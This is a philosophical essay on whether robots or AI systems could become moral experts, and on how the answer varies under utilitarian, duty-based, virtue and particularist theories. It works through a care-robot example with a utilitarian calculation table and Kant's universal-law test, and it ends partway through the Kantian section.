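# Whether robots can become moral experts, and how the answer depends on the correct moral theory

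## What a moral expert is, and what it means for a robot to be one

A moral expert is someone whose moral judgment, conduct or understanding is markedly better than most people's. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether moral experts exist. The newer question of whether a machine could become one belongs to machine ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with machines making moral decisions. The answer depends partly on what engineers can build and partly on what good moral judgment is, which moral philosophers still disagree about.

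Suppose a robot looks after an elderly man in his home. Every morning it brings him his heart medicine, and one morning he says he doesn't want it. The robot could drop the matter, ask him why, bring the tablets back in an hour, ring his daughter or ring the clinic. To choose well, it would need to know some facts, such as what one missed dose does to a patient like him and whether he is thinking clearly that day. But a carer who knew all these facts could still give too little or too much weight to the man's say over his own body. She could also fail to see that ringing his daughter would feel to him like a betrayal, or that he is refusing because he is frightened and won't say so. Someone who regularly got cases like this right, when most carers get a fair number of them wrong, would have a good claim to be a moral expert.

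The comparison with most carers matters because expertise is comparative. *Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez‑López and Rueda 2023), which defends the idea that AI systems could give expert moral advice, borrows a definition from the philosopher Jonathan Matheson and colleagues. On that definition, a person is an expert in a domain, at a given time and relative to a given population, if she has unusually extensive knowledge of the domain and is unusually skilled at applying it to new questions, compared with others in that population. So an expert can make mistakes, and she can stop being an expert without getting any worse if everybody else improves. A care robot could be an expert relative to the general public but quite ordinary relative to nurses with twenty years on a geriatric ward.

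Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that nearly everyone already knows the presumptions against lying and causing injury and in favour of keeping promises, so an expert has to know a good deal more than that. He adds that the extra knowledge may cover only one area, such as the ethics of war or of corporate accounting. Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral expertise*, think philosophers have concentrated too much on all-things-considered verdicts about what is right, when moral expertise usually consists of several abilities, each useful in some domains and not others. If they are right, the question "can a robot be a moral expert?" is slightly misleading, since a robot could be excellent at judging what to do when a patient refuses tablets but very bad at judging inheritance disputes.

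### Judging, acting and analysing

The philosopher Julia Driver, quoted by Rodríguez‑López and Rueda, distinguishes three forms of moral expertise. An expert judge reaches true moral judgments more often than other people. An expert practitioner acts well more often. An expert in moral analysis has unusual insight into the nature of morality. Cholbi compares this to expertise in a language. A fluent speaker, a grammarian and a gifted poet all have some claim to be experts, but being one of them doesn't guarantee being another.

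In the sickroom, the judge is the one who can tell that the tablets should wait an hour. The practitioner waits the hour and then comes back with them in a way that doesn't humiliate the patient. An analyst could explain what consent is and why it matters, and could do so from a library without ever having met a patient. (Moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that one can use in new cases, is something else again, and whether an expert judge needs it is in dispute.)

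Temptation and self-interest lead people to act against their own moral judgments. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor (2009) asks why engineers couldn't build robots that resist both, robots "more like angels than we are". Such robots would act on their judgments more reliably than we do, but good judgment still wouldn't guarantee good conduct. A robot can misread a face or handle a cup clumsily, and a machine that can correctly say what should be done won't necessarily do it. Whether robots can become moral experts is mostly a question about judgment, but on some moral theories judgment and conduct are hard to separate.

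### Two models of how an expert gets it right

Driver classifies experts by what they are good at, which leaves open how they do it. According to Rodríguez‑López and Rueda, Jones and Schroeter find two models of this in the literature.

The first is intellectual, and its classic statement is *Moral Experts*, a very short article by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972). Singer attacked the respectable view of the time, expressed by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers". In the text of a lecture given in Oxford, Singer (2024) describes what he calls a startling change in moral philosophy since he arrived there as a graduate student in 1969, and he counts his attack on Broad as part of it.

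*Moral Experts* argues that moral expertise is possible. If a society's moral code were perfect and nobody disputed it or its application, a good person could live by it without reflection. No society has such a code, so a good person has to work out what to do, which is difficult. Singer's example is whether to eat meat. One needs to know about the capacity of animals to suffer, how farms rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects health, and whether giving up meat would yield more food or less. One then has to decide which of this information is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and watch for bias, since a person who likes meat has a motive for finding it permissible. Someone who knows the concepts and the arguments, and who has plenty of time, will reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

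Singer is a well-known utilitarian, but his argument does not presuppose utilitarianism. He says that the reasoning might be a calculation of happiness and suffering, an effort to put oneself in other people's positions, or a weighing of duties against each other. Several of his steps also look like work for a computer, and gathering information certainly does. His condition about time seems to favour professors, but Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, objects that needing a long time is no mark of an expert. An expert cook or chess player is faster than a beginner, and an expert at drawing moral conclusions should be too. This objection supports the case for robots. Selecting what is relevant looks like the least mechanical step, and Singer includes it among the hard parts but says almost nothing about it.

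The second model starts from that step. Jones and Schroeter describe its central ability as "a capacity to discern the moral salience of considerations in particular contexts", and they trace it to virtue theory and particularism. Such an expert has learned through long practice to notice what matters in the case in front of her, and she may not have read any moral philosophy. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce draw a related contrast between people who give better guidance on moral questions and people who behave better than most. Their example of the second group, taken from another philosopher, is Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to the features of the situation that matter. If asked to explain, she may say only that it was the right thing to do.

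Singer's model would exclude Julie, which seems too strict. The other model, taken alone, would count too many people as experts. Bina and colleagues observe that a person whose trained intuitions fit the accepted morality of her time may be confidently wrong wherever that morality is wrong, and that someone who can't give reasons is poorly equipped to respond when others disagree with her. They conclude that there are two kinds of moral expert, one who helps with unusual and complicated decisions and one who serves as an example in ordinary life. This seems right, and it means that an advisory program for a hospital ethics committee and a robot in an old man's kitchen might have to meet quite different standards.

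### Doubts about whether there are any moral experts

A robot cannot become a moral expert if the very idea of one makes no sense, and many philosophers have thought that it doesn't.

One argument against moral expertise is that there are no objective moral facts, and so nothing for a moral expert to know. Rodríguez‑López and Rueda reply that this begs the question against everyone who believes in moral facts. They add that even if moral judgments are subjective, we can still rank them, as we rank the judgments of film and music critics, and that we recognise experts in economics and genetic counselling whose advice rests partly on value judgments. Singer had made a similar point about emotivism, the theory that moral judgments express feelings. He argued that only a crude version of it, which few philosophers hold, implies that anyone's moral views are as good as anyone else's. The philosopher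 Sarah McGrath argues, in a passage quoted in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, that if there are moral facts, and some of them are deep and far from obvious, it would be surprising if we were all equally good at finding them.

These replies work, but they leave us with a weaker kind of moral expert. Driver's expert judge arrives at true judgments more often than other people, so there can be no such judge if there are no moral truths. An expert would then only be someone better informed and more consistent than the rest of us. A robot might well be that, but it would be a lesser achievement than people usually have in mind when they ask about moral expertise.

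Disagreement among philosophers is another reason for doubt. With the same books and evidence, they still reach opposite conclusions about abortion or eating animals. Rodríguez‑López and Rueda answer that people exaggerate the disagreement. Different theories often lead to the same verdict, many disputes turn out to be about facts, and where experts do conflict we can consult several, as we do in medicine. The philosopher Dien Ho, whose view Cholbi discusses at length, replies that quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists. Cholbi objects, with good reason, that physicists who differ over fundamental theory can still predict the same instrument readings. The moral counterpart of an instrument reading is the verdict on a case, and people turn to a moral expert precisely when they are unsure of that verdict.

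Mintz-Woo deals with disagreement by asking less of the expert. A strong moral expert knows which moral position is correct and soundly infers what follows from it. A weak moral expert knows which positions might be correct and can validly infer what follows from each, but doesn't know which is true. He thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. Their disagreement doesn't count against this kind of expertise, because two people can agree about what utilitarianism implies for the refused tablets even if one of them rejects utilitarianism. A machine could presumably aim for weak expertise too. But the old man's robot has to decide what to do about the tablets this morning, and it can't do that just by knowing what each theory implies.

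Bina and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries, in which a large majority said that moral expertise exists. Almost half credited philosophers with both superior analytical skill and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases, and almost 40% with superior analytical skill. But philosophers have a stake in the answer, and experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which Bina and colleagues also cite, found that moral philosophers are just as prone as other people to biases such as framing effects, where the wording of a problem changes the answer. Horvath and Wiegmann ran a large online study of such influences on philosophers, and in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* they call the question whether philosophers have expert intuitions "anything but settled". *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*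 sensibly proposes asking under which conditions philosophers succeed in exercising expertise, instead of whether they have it. The evidence of bias counts against philosophers as moral experts, but not against moral expertise as such. It also suggests that a judge who gave the same answer however the question was worded would have one advantage over philosophers.

Another objection is that everyone is already a moral expert, so no one stands out as one. We all make moral decisions every day, and on a Kantian view every rational person can recognise the moral law. But everyone can be competent at something while some people are better at it, as with speaking a native language. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, argue more generally that the debate has stalled because people define expertise as exclusive and confuse it with authority. Keith Dowding, a recent sceptic,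 agrees that we should accept advice on moral issues from some agencies, but denies that the authority we give them rests on anyone's superior knowledge of what is moral.

Gilbert Ryle argued that people cannot forget the difference between right and wrong the way they forget a date, though they can stop caring about it. He concluded that knowing the difference is mostly a matter of caring, and that the honest man is not "even a bit of an expert at anything". Singer replies that honesty is an easy example because it is simple until it conflicts with something else. If a wealthy man overpays you, should you tell him or send the money to famine relief? Caring about doing right will not settle that question, and many people who cared a great deal have done harm. This reply succeeds as a defence of human experts, but it gives less support to the case for robot experts, since Singer grants that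 caring is essential and denies only that it is enough.

A last doubt, perhaps the most serious, comes from psychology. People become experts at chess or surgery through practice with accurate feedback. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that if nobody can satisfactorily establish whether a moral judgment was correct, accurate feedback is impossible and a high standard of moral expertise is unlikely to develop. This objection applies at least as much to machines that learn from examples as to people, because somebody has to supply the right answers. Still, moral life does contain some feedback. Rodríguez‑López and Rueda mention a hot-tempered man who repeatedly finds that, after a couple of days, he agrees with what his calmer friend thought at once. This gives him evidence, without any theory of ethics, that his friend judges better than he does.

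### Being a moral agent and being an expert

If moral expertise is possible, must a robot be a moral agent to have it? Moor, who counts software as well as physical machines as robots, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, such as a cash machine that pays out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what should be done, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free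 will, as normal adult humans do. A pill dispenser that locks itself after the daily dose is an implicit ethical agent. The care robot is an explicit one if it represents the man's refusal, his health and his privacy as things that matter and bases its choice on them.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use the term "artificial moral agent" only for the explicit and full kinds. Such a machine takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgments and acts on them in new situations, without a person directing it at the time. They also distinguish explicit agents that work in one domain from general ones that could handle almost any moral situation.

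A robot can be an explicit moral agent without having enough moral expertise for anyone to consult it. Formosa and Ryan describe a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that will maximise total happiness. They classify the car as an explicit moral agent but call its judgment simplistic.

Expertise without agency seems possible as well. The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed SocrAI, a conversational assistant modelled on Socrates, which would supply facts, point out ambiguities and bad logic, and leave the decision to the user. Rodríguez‑López and Rueda argue that SocrAI, which nobody had yet put to use when they wrote, would qualify as a moral expert, though they explicitly do not claim that a machine can act morally. They rely on a generous definition of expertise, which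 requires only helping people see more clearly what they have good moral reasons for doing. By Driver's standard, SocrAI could not be an expert judge, because it is meant to take no position of its own.

Moor separates both of these from the question of whether we should let a competent robot decide. A robot might know what someone ought to have for dinner, but she could still reasonably prefer to choose for herself. In other cases, he thinks it might be wise to hand over the decision. He suggests the distribution of aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human effort was dangerously incompetent.

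Moor thinks that an expert need not be a full ethical agent with a conscious mind. A chess program can play well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he sees no reason why ethical decisions should be different. But everyone agrees what winning at chess is, and the program receives a complete description of the board. In ethics, as Bina and colleagues remark, the ends are in dispute, and there may be no description of the sickroom that already identifies what matters in it. How well the analogy holds depends on how closely ethics resembles chess, and that depends on which moral theory is correct.

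### Four moral theories and a conditional question

*Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. On this view, the old man's wish to refuse his medicine matters only because respecting or overriding it affects his well-being and other people's.

A *duty-based theory* holds that principles other than maximising good results require some acts and forbid others. Immanuel Kant's is the best known, and one of his tests is whether a person could will the principle she is acting on as a universal law. On such a theory, hiding the tablets in the man's porridge may be wrong even if it would make him better off.

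*Virtue ethics* explains right action through what a person of good character would do and why. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought moral virtue required practical wisdom. According to the catalogue summary of Driver's *Uneasy virtue* (2001), someone with practical wisdom reasons well about what to do and notices which features of a situation matter morally. A wise carer's tact and patience with the old man are part of what makes her response right.

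*Particularism* is the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, because the same feature of a situation can favor different actions in different cases. The man's request to be left alone is normally a reason to leave him alone, but if he makes it in a moment of despair, it may be a reason to stay. Cholbi explains that Jonathan Dancy, the view's leading defender, denies that there are true principles even about the moral relevance of features such as causing harm.

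For each moral theory, we can ask what an expert would have to be able to do if that theory were correct, and whether a robot could do it. Cholbi says that if utilitarianism is correct, a moral expert must accept it and appeal to it in giving advice, and likewise for Kantianism, because the correct theory explains why a verdict is true. Ho disagrees, arguing that people solve plenty of moral problems without a theory. We can ask the question about robots without settling this dispute, because the correct theory determines what counts as getting a case right, and so what an expert must be good at, even if she doesn't need to know the theory.

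If utilitarianism is correct, a moral expert must estimate better than most people how each option will affect everyone's well-being. If a duty-based theory is correct, she must know the principles, interpret them for the case, and decide what to do when two of them conflict. If virtue ethics is correct, she must see the situation as a practically wise person would, and perhaps also respond from the right motives. If particularism is correct, she must pick out what matters in the case without a principle that settles this in advance. We can ask whether a robot could do each of these things before we know which theory is true. The same robot, making the same decision about the tablets, might be an expert if one theory is correct but not if another is.

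## If utilitarianism is correct: moral judgment as calculation

Of the four theories, utilitarianism offers robots the easiest route to moral expertise. It makes whether an act is right depend on an amount of well-being, and computers are good at calculating amounts. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century English philosopher who gave the theory its classic form, described applying it as "moral arithmetic".

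### The sum

On the usual modern version, the expected well-being of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σᵢ Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × vᵢ(*o*)

where *o* stands for a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and vᵢ(*o*) is how good or bad the outcome would be for person *i*. In words: for each person, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Then add up the totals for everyone. The right act is the one with the highest sum, and if two acts tie for first place, both are right. Everybody's well-being enters with the same weight, and the formula has no term for who is choosing.

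The formula includes probabilities because neither people nor robots know what will happen. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker distinguishes this expected-value view from the view that only actual consequences count. Suppose the care robot waits an hour before offering the old man his tablets again, and in that hour he has a stroke that nobody could have foreseen. Waiting was still right on the expected-value view, but wrong on the other. An expert would want the formula on either view, just as a good poker player bets on the odds and comes out ahead over a year despite losing some hands.

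The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* warns that the formula may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, such as human extinction. Most people ignore such chances, which is a mistake if the formula is correct. A robot that applied the formula strictly would take them into account.

### A program called Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that does this sum. The two Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, lists it under a 2004 workshop. Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure and judges each act separately. The user describes each act and, for each person it affects, rates the likely effect on a five-step scale from very pleasurable to very displeasurable and says whether it is very likely, somewhat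 likely or not very likely. Jeremy converts the ratings into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, multiplies each rating by its likelihood, adds up the products for each act, and displays the act or acts with the highest total.

A fuller version of the algorithm also multiplies by how long the feeling lasts, for example in days. This is closer to Bentham's calculus, which has seven factors. According to a summary from Lander University, intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon the feeling will come) describe a pleasure or pain by itself. Fecundity is the chance that more of the same feeling will follow, purity is the chance that the opposite feeling won't, and extent is the number of people affected. The algorithm keeps intensity, duration and certainty, and accounts for extent by adding up over people. Dropping propinquity is arguably an improvement,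 since a toothache next year will hurt as much as one tomorrow. But without fecundity and purity, the user has to remember to include the after-effects herself.

In the old man's case, suppose an hour's delay is medically harmless, and the robot is choosing between ringing his daughter now and waiting an hour before it offers the tablets again. If it rings her, he will very likely feel humiliated for the rest of the day. His daughter may be relieved for a couple of days that somebody told her, but she will leave her son's school play to drive over, and the boy will be very upset. If the robot waits, the old man may be glad that it left him in peace, and his daughter may hear about it later and fret for two days. The figures below are invented, and each entry is intensity × days × probability.

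| Act | Old man | Daughter | Grandson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the daughter | −1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | +1 × 2 × 0.5 = +1.0 | −2 × 1 × 0.8 = −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Wait an hour | +1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Waiting is the better option, though both are bad. If the daughter makes the same decision but counts her own feelings double, ringing rises to −0.4 and waiting falls to −1.5, so the calculation favors ringing. If the robot treats everyone equally but leaves out the boy, whom it has never met, ringing comes to +0.2 and waiting to −0.5. The calculation again favors ringing, even though every multiplication is correct.

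A small error in the estimates can do the same. Suppose both of the daughter's probabilities are really 0.8 rather than 0.5, which is one step higher on Jeremy's scale. Ringing then comes to −0.8 and waiting to −1.1. So perfect arithmetic is of little use without good estimates, and whether anyone can forecast and measure well-being this precisely is a separate, harder question.

### What the machine would do better

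Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as people, and perhaps better, given the same data. Some researchers expect robots more generally to outperform people ethically at some point, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey covering 48 ethical machines. The case for machines rests on several supposed advantages, only some of which have much to do with utilitarianism.

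People rarely calculate which act will turn out best. They form an impression instead. Computers add better than we do, so a program that does the arithmetic strictly should make fewer mistakes. This matters to a utilitarian because a judge who adds wrongly may choose the wrong act. But the advantage is small in a case like the old man's, because a carer can easily add −0.8 to 1.0, and if she goes wrong about the tablets it will be for some other reason. The advantage is larger for a minister who has to divide a vaccine budget among forty towns, because she could not do the sum in her head even if she had all the figures.

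Impartiality is a greater advantage, mainly because utilitarianism requires it. If everyone's well-being counts equally, a carer who gives extra weight to her own family will sometimes get the answer wrong. Nearly everyone favours themselves and the people they love, so if utilitarianism is correct, nearly everyone's moral judgment contains a systematic error, and a robot has a lower standard to beat.

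But whether a particular robot is impartial depends on how it is programmed. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, imagines two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. A third car swerves towards the car with five. If the car with one occupant drives itself off the road, the other can move into its lane and the five will escape. Two impartial cars that could communicate would do this. But a manufacturer could just as easily program the car with one occupant always to protect that person, perhaps because customers prefer it, and the car would then stay in its lane.

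The word "completeness" is used for two different advantages. Anderson and colleagues use it for a property of theories, where a theory is complete if it determines how to act in any dilemma. Utilitarianism is complete in this sense, because in any finite list of sums, either one is the highest or several tie for highest. Della Foresta emphasizes this, arguing that a robot built on Kantian rules cannot proceed when two of its rules conflict, whereas a robot that follows consequentialism (the family of theories, including utilitarianism, on which only consequences make acts right) always has an answer.

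No moral theory can guarantee that a robot will consider every option and every person. Anderson and colleagues think an ideal program would consider all possible actions. But Jeremy compares only the acts that the user types in and counts only the people she names, so if she forgot the grandson, Jeremy would leave him out too. A robot that generated its own options might find more than a tired carer does, such as ringing the pharmacist, but its makers would have to show that it could.

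Robots also don't get tired. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Byford cites research on self-driving cars suggesting that it may be "overly optimistic" to expect people to remain alert during a ride. He adds that in some domains people could not react fast enough to make a considered decision. This is a good reason for using machines, but it doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because a carer who isn't paying attention will judge badly whichever moral theory is correct.

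The last supposed advantage of machines is that they lack self-interest. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the same paper, says that machines should never be free to step outside moral thinking for selfish reasons, as people sometimes do. Designers would have to ensure this, because it will not happen automatically. Utilitarianism allows an agent to count her own well-being, but only as one person's among many. If a robot feels nothing, it has no well-being to count, but it can still have a goal that competes with everyone's well-being. If its makers had trained it to maximise the number of tablets swallowed, it might badger the old man as relentlessly as any selfish carer.

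A popular objection is that a utilitarian robot would need to be almost omniscient. Della Foresta replies that it only needs to do at least as well as people, who are further from omniscience than a machine is. This is the right kind of reply because expertise is comparative, and it is the core of the case for utilitarian robots. But it assumes that the robot has at least as much relevant information as a person would, and the robot may not know about the school play, as the daughter does.

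Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* offers a different argument, that utilitarian views are easier to write down for a machine than their rivals. Many rival theories treat direct and indirect consequences differently, and it is unclear how to define the difference for a machine that doesn't think about causes as we do. AI researchers also already design agents around utility and reward functions, which give numerical scores to states of the world. Utilitarianism therefore has a convenient form for programmers, but the scores in an actual system need not measure well-being; a chess program's scores, for example, do not.

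### When an expert should not calculate

Most utilitarians think it would be a mistake to calculate before every decision, as the case so far assumes a utilitarian expert would. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished two things that act utilitarianism might be, an account of what makes acts right, now called a *criterion of rightness*, and a method for making decisions, now called a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness applies whether or not anyone consults it. The distinction answers critics who call the theory useless because nobody could do all the calculations. A theory can correctly describe what makes acts right even if it is a poor guide to use when making decisions.

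Askell (2017) holds in *Act utilitarianism* that using the utilitarian criterion of right action as a decision procedure often produces worse results, and that we should use it mainly to reflect on large decisions and follow simpler maxims for everyday ones. If calculating makes things go worse, utilitarianism itself implies that we shouldn't calculate.

R. M. Hare turned this into a theory of two levels of moral thinking. People follow simple rules and trained reactions at the intuitive level, and ask which act, or which set of rules, would be best at the critical level. Hare imagined an archangel with no human limitations, who always knows which option would maximise well-being and never needs rules, and a prole so limited that he should always rely on them. Most of us are somewhere between these extremes. Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who usually acts from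 love or habit rather than calculation, but who would change his way of life if he came to believe that it wasn't for the best.

Hare's case for rules depends on human limitations that a robot might not share, so a robot may belong at a different place on his scale. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short 2023 workshop paper, argues that the right procedure depends on the agent's capacities, so some machines should use different procedures from people. This seems correct, and it suggests that robots should calculate more as they improve. If the problem with calculating is that it takes too long, or that people make mistakes under pressure, better machines will have less of that problem.

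But some reasons for following rules don't depend on how well the robot can calculate. The old man confides in his robot because he expects it to keep what he says private. If he learns that it will call his daughter whenever it calculates that doing so would produce more good, he will stop confiding in it, and he and his daughter may both be worse off. Calculating more accurately would not fix this, because the harm comes from his knowing how the robot decides rather than from any one decision.

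Coordination is another such reason. Suppose two robots must each choose plan A or plan B. They produce 10 units of well-being if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and none if they choose differently. If each has good grounds to expect the other to choose B, each does the most good it can by choosing B. Neither has misapplied the formula, but together they produce 6 units when they could have produced 10. A shared rule of choosing A would have solved the problem. Hayward, in *Doing Our "Best"?*, argues from utilitarian premises that agents who think about their options collectively can reach better outcomes than strict act utilitarians can. Robots that can talk to each other might agree on A, as Della Foresta's cars would, but most robots will have to coordinate with people as well.

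This affects what we should mean by a utilitarian expert. Driver's expert judge is right more often than other people, but a utilitarian cares about how much good and harm result, and how often someone is right is a poor guide to that. A robot might choose the best act on ninety-nine mornings out of a hundred and on the hundredth do more harm than a mediocre carer does in a year. A utilitarian should prefer the carer, even though the robot is right more often.

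### A robot with rules and a calculator

The philosopher William Bauer has proposed a machine with both of Hare's levels. It would contain established moral rules and a utility calculator. It would normally follow the rules but could use the calculator when they conflict, and learning systems might help it find new rules. Bauer thinks this would work better than a machine that calculates from scratch each time. He developed the proposal in response to Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, who want to build a virtuous machine. He argues that a rule-based utilitarian machine could reproduce its most important strengths and bring further benefits.

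Settling conflicts this way may make people lose confidence in rules that give way to calculation. Bauer answers that machines don't have this problem, since confidence plays no part in how they work. But the old man's confidence still matters, because it was one of the reasons for having rules. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) criticizes both the virtuous and the utilitarian designs and traces their problems to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning.

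The hardest part of such a design is deciding when the calculator should take over. If it runs only when rules conflict, the robot will sometimes obey a rule when breaking it would do far more good. If it always runs to check for exceptions, the robot is doing the constant calculation that the rules were meant to avoid. A sensible compromise is to calculate only when the stakes are high, but the robot then needs a quick way to tell when they are.

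Hooker points out that act consequentialists recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules but deny that rules help make acts right. Suppose the robot keeps the old man's secret, as its rules require, when telling his daughter would have done slightly more good. Act consequentialists would say that it followed the best procedure but acted wrongly. Rule consequentialists include rules in their criterion of rightness, so they could say that it acted rightly. So even if we knew that some form of utilitarianism was true, we might still disagree about whether the robot had judged correctly.

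Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, repeats a familiar objection to utilitarianism, in which a doctor could kill one healthy, lonely man and use his organs to save five people. Killing him seems to maximise happiness but also seems monstrous. *Some specifics on two level utilitarianism*, a forum post, gives the standard reply that the doctor should not do it, mainly because a good decision procedure isn't the same as the criterion of right action. A doctor who kills patients whenever doing so seems to maximise happiness will make terrible mistakes, and people will stop going to hospital.

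This reply works well for human doctors partly because they are fallible. The more reliably a robot could identify the rare cases in which killing would be best overall, the weaker the reply would become. So if act utilitarianism is true, a robot might become a better moral judge while seeming more monstrous to people.

### Should a robot have projects of its own?

Grau mainly discusses a different objection, using the film *I, Robot*. Its hero, Del Spooner, hates robots because one of them saved him from drowning and let a little girl die. Del had a 45% chance of survival and the girl had 11%. "11% is more than enough," he says, and he thinks a human being would have known that. Given those odds, the robot was probably right. Saving the girl would have been the better choice only if her survival was worth about four times as much as Del's. If only years of life counted and he had forty left,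 she would have needed more than a hundred and sixty. Grau notes that other things could count in her favour, such as her family's grief, but he thinks Del's real complaint is that the robot calculated at all.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams similarly objected to moral theories that require strict impartiality. In his example, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he saves his wife both because she is his wife and because saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, he has had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Williams believed that utilitarianism undermines people's integrity because it requires them to set aside the attachments and projects that make them who they are whenever doing so would increase total utility. Grau calls this the integrity objection, and he doesn't think the distinction between criterion and procedure removes it. Even if utilitarianism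 lets the man act from love, it does so because this increases total utility, and Grau finds that justification troubling in itself.

Grau considers this objection powerful when applied to people but weak against utilitarian robots. A robot's designers largely decide whether it has projects that could conflict with impartial morality. Grau suggests that they should leave such projects out, and that it might be wrong to build a robot that cares about a life of its own and then require it to sacrifice that life for total utility.

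He seems right that a robot without projects has no integrity to lose. But utilitarianism is a claim about every agent, so it can't be true for robots and false for people. If the integrity objection succeeds for people, utilitarianism is false, and the correct theory gives people some permission to favour their own projects and families. A robot with no projects or family would have no use for that permission, so on this point its duties would be the same as a utilitarian's. If the objection fails and utilitarianism is true, the strain that Williams describes still counts in the calculation, like any other unhappiness. A robot could do the right thing without that strain. Either way, as far as acting is concerned, the objection leaves robots better placed than people.

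The integrity objection applies to a program like Jeremy, which only advises people, in a way that it doesn't apply to a robot acting by itself. If a robot tells a man to save the stranger, the man himself has to leave his wife to drown, and his attachments are as strong as they would have been without the advice. Grau also concludes that a utilitarian machine would be an unsuitable adviser for people on acts that affect others, but for a different reason.

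That reason concerns the people whom the robot's actions affect. The American philosopher John Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It allows benefits to others to outweigh one person's suffering, and most of us don't think that gains to five people compensate the man whose organs they received. A violation of his rights is just as bad if a robot commits it, however the robot's character is designed. Grau therefore rejects robots that act as utilitarians towards people, although he thinks utilitarian principles might suit sentient robots in their dealings with each other, provided that they had no individual identity.

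This objection, unlike the one about integrity, counts equally against human and robot utilitarians. If it succeeds, utilitarianism is false, and a robot that maximised well-being perfectly would not be a moral expert, however good its forecasts were. Anderson and colleagues, who made Jeremy, rejected hedonistic act utilitarianism because it could permit killing one person to save five, and went on to build programs that weigh several duties against each other.

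## If morality is a set of duties: principles that must be interpreted and weighed

Duty-based theories can forbid the doctor to kill one healthy man for his organs, no matter how many patients the organs would save. We can write down a principle such as "keep your promises", and computers are good at following instructions, so these theories also look suitable for machines. But somebody has to decide what counts as a promise, whether a particular promise still binds, and what to do if keeping it would hurt someone. How much of this a robot could do depends on which duty-based theory is correct. Kant proposed a single test for every act, whereas the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed several duties that can conflict.

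### Kant's test as a program

Kant's universal law test applies to an agent's maxim, the principle behind an act, which states what the agent does, in what circumstances and for what purpose. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considers the test a promising basis for machine ethics because programmers could formalise its procedure. The machine would state the maxim of the act it is considering, suppose that everyone acts on that maxim, and look for a contradiction.

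Suppose the care robot is considering hiding the old man's tablets in his porridge. Its maxim is "when a patient refuses his medicine, I will hide it in his food so that he takes it without knowing". If every carer did this, patients would find out and start checking their food. The trick works only on people who don't expect it, so the robot can't consistently want it to work and want everyone to use it. Kant argued the same way against borrowing money on a false promise to repay it.

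The contradiction doesn't follow from the porridge maxim alone. The robot also has to know that patients talk to each other and that a suspicious man checks his breakfast. Powers considers three views of how the test works. On the simplest, mere consistency, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, he warns that a consistency test may be vacuous because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, which wouldn't include the porridge maxim.

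Another view adds commonsense reasoning through non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, a carer should bring a patient his medicine, until she learns that the pharmacy has recalled it. This is closer to how people think, but the robot would need a great deal of common sense. On Powers's remaining view, moral deliberation resembles revising one's beliefs when a new one doesn't fit. A robot that worked this way might test each new maxim against the ones it already accepted. It would then be only as good as its starting maxims, since a thoroughly paternalistic set can also be coherent.

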